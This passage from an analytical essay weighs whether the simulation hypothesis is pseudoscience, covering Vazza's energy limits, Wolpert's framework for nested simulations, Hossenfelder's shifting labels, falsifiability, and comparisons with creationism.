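where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then multiplies the number of bits by k_B T ln 2, the least energy that a computer at temperature T must give off as heat to erase one bit (k_B is Boltzmann's constant). For T he takes 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. With the energies converted to joules, his three cases come out as follows.

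| What the simulators compute | Finest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth, in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth, in coarse detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

Simulating the visible universe would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times as much energy as it contains. Simulating the Earth in full detail would require converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, then using roughly the same amount again at every time step. These requirements rule out a full simulation by anyone whose universe resembles ours. Bostrom had already called a full simulation infeasible.

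Simulating the coarse Earth would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about two minutes, but the obstacle is speed. Vazza chose the resolution to match the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected, because neutrinos pass through the planet. Light crosses that distance in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so he has the computer update every bit more than 10³¹ times per simulated second. Even a black hole, which he takes to be the fastest possible computer, would need between about 1.3 million and 100 million years for each simulated second. (Vazza's text gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the number of seconds he reports equals 1.3 million years.) Running the simulation in real time would take at least 10⁶⁶ watts.

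Bostrom replies that critiques like Vazza's miss the point because they assume a fully comprehensive simulation. This objection is fair even against Vazza's coarse version of the Earth, which still computes all of the planet's rock at the resolution of a neutrino. Observers never see that rock, only a flash in a detector, and physicists already simulate neutrinos crossing the Earth on ordinary computers, using the density of the rock and the probability of a collision. Vazza allows that the simulators could keep astronomers busy with fake data for "a modest amount of extra computing resources", but he doesn't explain why neutrino physicists should be harder to fool.

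His result also depends heavily on the time step. If the simulation only had to resolve the shortest interval that anyone has measured directly, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, he calculates that a simulated second would take between 40 seconds and about three hours. The power required would still rival that of a quasar. The slowness would be a problem only for the simulators, since their subjects wouldn't notice it, as Aaronson pointed out in his reply to "Sabine". The energy figures are also open to challenge, because the minimum energy per bit applies to erasing information, and a reversible computer of the kind Hanson describes avoids most erasures. Vazza answers that some erasure is unavoidable, for instance to correct errors. That is true, but it doesn't justify figures that assume every bit is erased at every step.

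Simulating one mind and faking everything else would take the least computation. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ operations per second for a single human mind, against more than 10⁸⁰ for all the atoms in the observable universe. It infers that simulations needing little computation should be the most numerous, and adds that they may also control their glitches less well. Vazza concedes that his limits don't apply to a single simulated brain, but argues that once several people share a consistent world and do experiments in it, the computation needed "quickly escalates" towards that of his model of the Earth. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* calls this an assertion rather than an argument, and he does leave out the steps. But it also claims that the world needs to be coherent only at the point where somebody asks a question.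 That requirement is too weak, because the answers also have to agree with one another, as the neutrino records of 1987 did.

Hossenfelder gave a different reply to the single-brain idea in 2017. To make it *likely* that we are simulated, she argued, the programmer must create a great many simulated minds. Putting them all in one simulation is more efficient than faking a separate world for each, but then they form societies and start doing science, and the consistency problem returns. This is a good argument about what sensible simulators would do. It doesn't show that solitary simulations are impossible or even rare, but they would have to be extremely common to contain a large share of simulated minds. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, one simulation of human history contains as many minds as 100 billion simulations of a single person.

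### Simulations inside simulations

Hossenfelder also argues that Bostrom has to assume computational shortcuts because of the number of simulated beings in his argument. If a civilisation simulates many conscious beings, those beings will try to simulate others, who will do the same. A simulated computer has no computing power of its own, so the outermost machine has to do the computing for every level below it. In her view, the simulators then have to compress the information that the universe seems to contain, which again means filling in details on demand.

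Bostrom answers that the simulators could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end the simulation soon after the civilisation began to do so. Most civilisations would then be simulated but never run genuine simulations of their own. This answer works because his argument requires only one level of simulation. But anyone who believes we are simulated should then expect somebody to intervene before our descendants get far with ancestor-simulations. If the intervention killed everyone, Bostrom's first and third propositions would both be true.

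Some people make the stronger claim that each level of nested simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above, so the chain has to end. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, published in a journal in December 2025, tests such claims with a formal definition of simulation. He divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings. One universe simulates another if, for any starting state of the second and any later time, the computer in the first can be set up so that it eventually halts with the second universe's state at that time in its memory.

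Wolpert's argument relies mainly on two assumptions. The simulated universe must evolve by a rule that a computer could calculate, and the simulating universe must contain a computer that can run any program, with memory that can always be extended. It follows almost immediately that the second universe can simulate the first, because some program calculates the first universe's evolution and the computer can run it. Wolpert also assumes that time advances in steps and that the rule is deterministic, though he says random events would be easy to add.

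Wolpert's more surprising result is that a universe meeting both conditions can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. He relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows that a program can use a complete description of itself in its own calculations. This avoids an endless regress in which the computer must simulate itself simulating itself. The computer can therefore work out the state of the whole universe at a chosen moment, but it finishes only after that moment has passed. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), simulations need not degrade from one level to the next, and an infinite chain of them is consistent with the mathematics.

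This refutes the claim that deeper levels must be able to compute less, but it doesn't answer Hossenfelder's worry about resources. Wolpert says he does not investigate whether such a computer is physically possible in our universe, and he notes that cosmology might rule it out. A machine with unlimited memory and time can run any number of levels, but a real machine has to run them all with limited memory and time. If each level ran a thousand times slower than the one above it, a year three levels down would take a billion years at the top. Wolpert also assumes that a program for the simulated universe exists, while Hossenfelder complains that nobody has found one for ours.

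## Is "pseudoscience" the right word?

The word "pseudoscience" appears in the title of Hossenfelder's 2021 post and video but not in the transcript, where she calls the hypothesis "unscientific" and allows that it may be true. She has criticised the idea since at least 2017, and her description of what is wrong with it has changed several times.

### Her labels from 2017 to 2026

In the 2017 post on her blog, Backreaction, Hossenfelder denied that "the programmer did it" was science. "It's not even pseudoscience," she wrote. "It's just words." She complained that the phrase explains nothing. In the comments she called the argument that we probably live in a simulation "not even wrong", a physicist's insult for claims too vague to check. She allowed that we might live in one but thought it unlikely because, in her view, people vastly underestimate how hard it would be to make.

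In Nautilus' *Mind the Gap Between Science and Religion* (2019), Hossenfelder separated three claims that are all called the simulation hypothesis. The first is that the universe computes its own laws, which she considers trivially true. The second is that the universe works like the computers we build, by moving units of information around in discrete time steps. She regards this as testable and, as far as physicists have tested it, false. The third, which she calls "tech-bro monotheism", is that a superior intelligence programmed the universe. She argues that this isn't scientific, because nobody inside the simulation could test it, but that it doesn't conflict with science either and people may believe it if they want to.

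This is her most careful statement, and it explains how Hossenfelder can say both that experiments refute the simulation hypothesis and that no experiment could test it. The two statements would contradict each other if they were about the same claim, but she makes them about different ones. The failed searches for a lattice count against the second claim, though only for coarse grids, and don't bear on the third. In the same essay she also calls parallel worlds untestable and therefore unscientific. She doesn't use the word "pseudoscience" for either idea.

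The word "pseudoscience" is also missing from the 2022 book excerpt on Literary Hub, which reuses much of the 2021 transcript. In 2021 Hossenfelder said that living in some kind of computation is "not unscientific". The excerpt changes this to "not an outrageous claim" and drops her flat statement that the simulation hypothesis is unscientific. The book description that Skeptic published calls the hypothesis "ascientific" instead. Physics World's *Testing limits* explains her term as something that science cannot deal with at all. The TLS reviewer takes it to mean unobservable and not needed to explain what we can observe, and wishes she had stated it more clearly. The second condition has to matter more, since physicists accept quarks, which nobody has ever seen alone, because they need them to explain what they do see. "Ascientific" is milder than "pseudoscience" because it puts an idea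 outside science without accusing anybody of passing it off as science.

On 7 March 2026 Hossenfelder released a video called "The Simulation Hypothesis Gets Scientific Backing", which the Santa Fe Institute lists under its article on Wolpert's mathematical framework. Summify's machine-made summary of the video, which misspells Wolpert's name, describes a smaller change in her position than the reversal the title suggests. According to this summary, she considers the framework promising but less developed on the physics side, and suggests that studying the universe in which the programmer runs the simulation might help physicists find a theory of everything. She still objects that the simulators would have to compress or omit detail.

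If the summary is accurate, Hossenfelder now thinks the question can be made precise enough for scientists to work on, which is a change from "just words". The summary includes no claim by her that the hypothesis is likely or that anybody has found the missing program. "Backing" also overstates Wolpert's result, which gives conditions under which one universe could simulate another but no evidence that any universe does.

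### Explaining how

In 2021 Hossenfelder used the story of Jesus healing the blind to illustrate the difference between religion and science. She says the story is religious because it doesn't explain how the healing happened and believers take it on faith, not because such healing is impossible. Doctors, she says, may one day manage it. She says science requires an explanation of how something works.

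Taken literally, this rule excludes too much. Newton published his law of gravity without explaining how one mass pulls on another across empty space. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, decades before geologists had a convincing mechanism. Both were doing science, because their claims could have turned out to be false.

A more forgiving reading is that a scientific idea must explain something. Newton's law explained a great deal, because anyone could use it to calculate an orbit. "The programmer did it" fits every possible observation equally well, so it doesn't explain why we observe one thing and not another. Hossenfelder made this complaint in 2017, and it is better than her example from the Gospels. The simulation hypothesis fails this test as it stands. A defender could improve it by saying what kind of program the simulators use, as Beane and colleagues did with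 their cubic lattice, but that more specific claim could turn out to be wrong.

### Can any observation count for or against it?

Karl Popper's test is whether a theory rules out anything we could observe. It differs from Hossenfelder's 2021 test because a claim can be falsifiable without including a mechanism.

Bostrom answers in the FAQ that the hypothesis is clearly testable. The simulators could make a window pop up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation. There could also be indirect evidence, because anything that makes his first two propositions less likely makes the third more likely. Suppose you assign a 40% probability to early extinction, 40% to a lack of ancestor-simulations and 20% to our being simulated, and treat these as mutually exclusive. If you then learned that civilisations like ours practically always survive, you would drop the first option and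 keep the other two in proportion, which would raise the probability that we are simulated to about 33%.

This shows that evidence can bear on the hypothesis, at least for someone who accepts the simulation argument. But while a pop-up window from the simulators would nearly settle the matter, its absence is very weak evidence against the hypothesis. If you start at 20% and think there was a 1% chance that simulators would have announced themselves by now, the lack of an announcement should lower your estimate only to about 19.8%. And if simulators can tamper with experiments and memories, as Bostrom suggests, almost no experiment could refute the hypothesis. It therefore fails Popper's test, though it passes Bostrom's weaker one.

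Bostrom replies that most theoretical science cannot be settled by a simple experiment in the near term either. That is true, but scientists usually want a theory to make predictions that can be tested eventually. Einstein calculated in 1915 how far the Sun should bend starlight, and astronomers had to wait until 1919 to check. Nobody has derived a comparable number from the simulation hypothesis.

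Some philosophers and physicists think the evidence we already have counts against the simulation hypothesis. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation*, argues that simulation scenarios are less probable to begin with, and that his evidence is more likely if he is not in one. The physicist Sean Carroll, on his podcast Mindscape (2025), similarly recommends asking what the universe would look like if the hypothesis were true. He admits he has few expectations about this, but says that our universe doesn't look much like a simulated one and gives the idea very low credibility. The admission weakens his case, because if you don't know what a simulated universe would look like, you can't learn much from how ours looks, and your doubts have to come mainly from how plausible the idea seemed at the start. Ancestor-simulations are a particularly hard case, because their makers would try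 to make them look like ordinary history.

Hossenfelder's own position is hard to reconcile with the claim that the simulation hypothesis is strictly untestable. She thinks the hypothesis is unlikely because known physics is difficult to reproduce, which physicists learned by studying the world. If their discoveries can lower the probability that we are simulated, then evidence bears on the hypothesis, even if it can't settle the matter.

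### Is it a question at all?

Aaronson debated the simulation hypothesis with Chalmers in early 2024, on a panel at a philosophy-of-mind conference at Florida Atlantic University. According to Aaronson's account, he said that if he could never tell, even in principle, whether he was in a simulation, he might add the possibility to his list of worries as number 4,385. Chalmers quipped that a lack of empirical consequences makes for a bad scientific question but a good philosophical one.

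Chalmers also argued that if we were running a simulation, we could clearly say something meaningful by calling the beings inside it simulated, even if they could never find out. He concluded that the same statement must be meaningful when it is about us, unless truth depends on who is looking. Aaronson conceded only that a question with no empirical consequences would be "pre-meaningful", his own category for questions that he neither accepts as meaningful nor dismisses as meaningless until he has heard an argument. He says a question is meaningful to everyone if it has consequences for how we should live or what we should expect to see.

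Chalmers has the stronger argument here. If we are in a simulation, the simulators could point to the machine running it, so there is a fact about whether we are simulated. Aaronson's demand for consequences is a good test of whether a question deserves much time, and Bostrom nearly agrees with him on that. Asked what we should do if we are simulated, Bostrom recommends brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind.

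The commenter who signed as "Sabine" under Aaronson's post also asked in what sense a simulation is a simulation, and not just part of reality, if its creators can't interfere with it. It can be both. Forecasters who start a weather model and leave it alone have still made a simulation, because the storms in it depend on a computer and a program. Bostrom similarly says that if we are simulated, our world is one part of reality and the computer running it is another.

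### Monotheism and creationism

Hossenfelder thinks the hypothesis strongly resembles religion, though this doesn't make it one. She says that belief in an omniscient being who can interfere with the laws of nature, yet stays hidden, is common in monotheistic religions. Earlier that February, Petzold (2021) remarked that people once hailed violations of the laws of physics as miracles and now regard them as coding errors. SelfAwarePatterns agrees with Hossenfelder that whoever simulated a whole universe would in effect be our god or gods, but adds that they might not know we exist, since we could be an unforeseen side effect.

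Bostrom accepts that the simulators would resemble gods in some ways. They would have created our world, and they could watch everything in it, override its laws and give us an afterlife in another simulation. But he insists that they would be natural beings who obey the laws of their own universe. They would not be strictly omniscient or omnipotent, they might well be finite, and a god could perhaps have created them.

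This answers the charge that the simulators are supernatural, but it also exposes the hypothesis to Hossenfelder's other objections. Unlike an omnipotent god, a finite programmer needs an algorithm, so physicists can ask what the program is, how much computing it takes and how it avoids contradictions. They can't ask such questions about a miracle, so in this respect the simulation hypothesis is more open to scientific criticism than monotheism.

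Hossenfelder's transcript does not mention creationism, but other people compare the simulation hypothesis to it, for opposite purposes. Mind Matters' *Theoretical Physicist Argues, the Sim Universe Is Pseudoscience* (2021) quotes Casey Luskin, an advocate of intelligent design, who calls the hypothesis "Intelligent Design by Another Name". Luskin means this as a compliment, reasoning that if respected thinkers discuss a simulated universe, design must be a serious topic. Lishan Aklog, a listener who wrote to Carroll's podcast, calls the hypothesis creationism retold as science fiction and wonders why anyone respects it.

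The simulation hypothesis and young-Earth creationism both involve a hidden designer, but young-Earth creationists also say that the Earth is a few thousand years old and species did not evolve from common ancestors. Geologists and biologists have overwhelming evidence against both claims. Someone who thinks we are simulated can accept every result in geology and biology and add only that a computer produced it all. Hossenfelder makes the same distinction in her 2022 book. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Existential Physics* (2023), she calls people delusional if their beliefs conflict with confirmed knowledge but treats beliefs that don't as harmless, so by her own rule believing in a programmer is harmless.

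The parallel becomes closer when a believer explains away contrary evidence. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Henry Gosse argued that God had created the world with the marks of a past that never happened, including fossils, so no fossil could count against this claim. Bostrom's suggestion that simulators could alter instruments and memories protects the simulation hypothesis in the same way. But Gosse needed his defence against evidence that already existed, while Bostrom describes what simulators could do if a problem arose.

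### Passing something off as science

Carroll is willing to discuss both God and the simulation as hypotheses about the universe, and then to reject them. He makes an exception for the intelligent-design movement, because its leaders presented creationism as science to get it into public schools. He objects to that pretense, which is also part of a standard definition of pseudoscience. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that a doctrine is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and its main proponents try to create the impression that it is.

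Bostrom's argument does not fit this definition. He published it in a philosophy journal, says openly that it depends on empirical premises about technology, and helped correct its formula when he found a mistake. Physicists can fairly object to those premises. Hossenfelder's 2021 test exposes a real gap in them, since Bostrom doesn't explain how to write the program. The premises also pass Popper's test in principle, because if physicists showed that no computer could run a convincing world, his case for the third proposition would fail. A poorly supported premise may make an argument bad, but it doesn't make it pseudoscience.

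The hypothesis itself is only a claim, so whether it meets the second condition depends on who presents it and how. The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (2026) introduces it as a philosophical thought experiment, alongside Plato's cave and Descartes's demon. Nobody who presents it that way is pretending to do science. The 2022 term "ascientific" fairly describes this version if it means only that scientists cannot currently settle the claim.

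SelfAwarePatterns complains that people increasingly call anything they find implausible "pseudoscience", which weakens the word. The blogger would reserve it for ideas that science clearly contradicts, such as astrology, creationism and homeopathy, and calls the simulation hypothesis speculative metaphysics. The complaint is fair, but being contradicted by science is not enough to make an idea pseudoscience. Experiments contradict the nineteenth-century theory of the ether, and physicists simply call it wrong. One commenter under the post felt that "pseudoscience" implies a con game. The blogger replied that some quacks sincerely think they are doing science. Hansson's definition covers them too, since they still create a false impression.

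The charge is strongest against confident popular claims. Musk has said there is a "one in billions" chance that our reality is not a simulation. Bostrom's formula gives such a figure only if simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by billions to one, and only for someone practically certain of every assumption behind it. If you allow a 1% chance that such simulations are impossible, the chance that we are not simulated is at least 1%, ten million times larger than one in a billion. No calculation supports Musk's number, though it looks like the result of one. Tyson's "better than 50-50 odds" is more modest, but listeners may take it for a scientific finding because he is an astrophysicist.

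Even so, a businessman's offhand remark is hardly a doctrine, and "overconfident" describes it better than "pseudoscientific". Mind Matters also mentions a list of "15 irrefutable reasons" why we might be living in a simulation. No observation has confirmed the hypothesis, so anyone who offers such a list as science comes much closer to deserving Hossenfelder's label.
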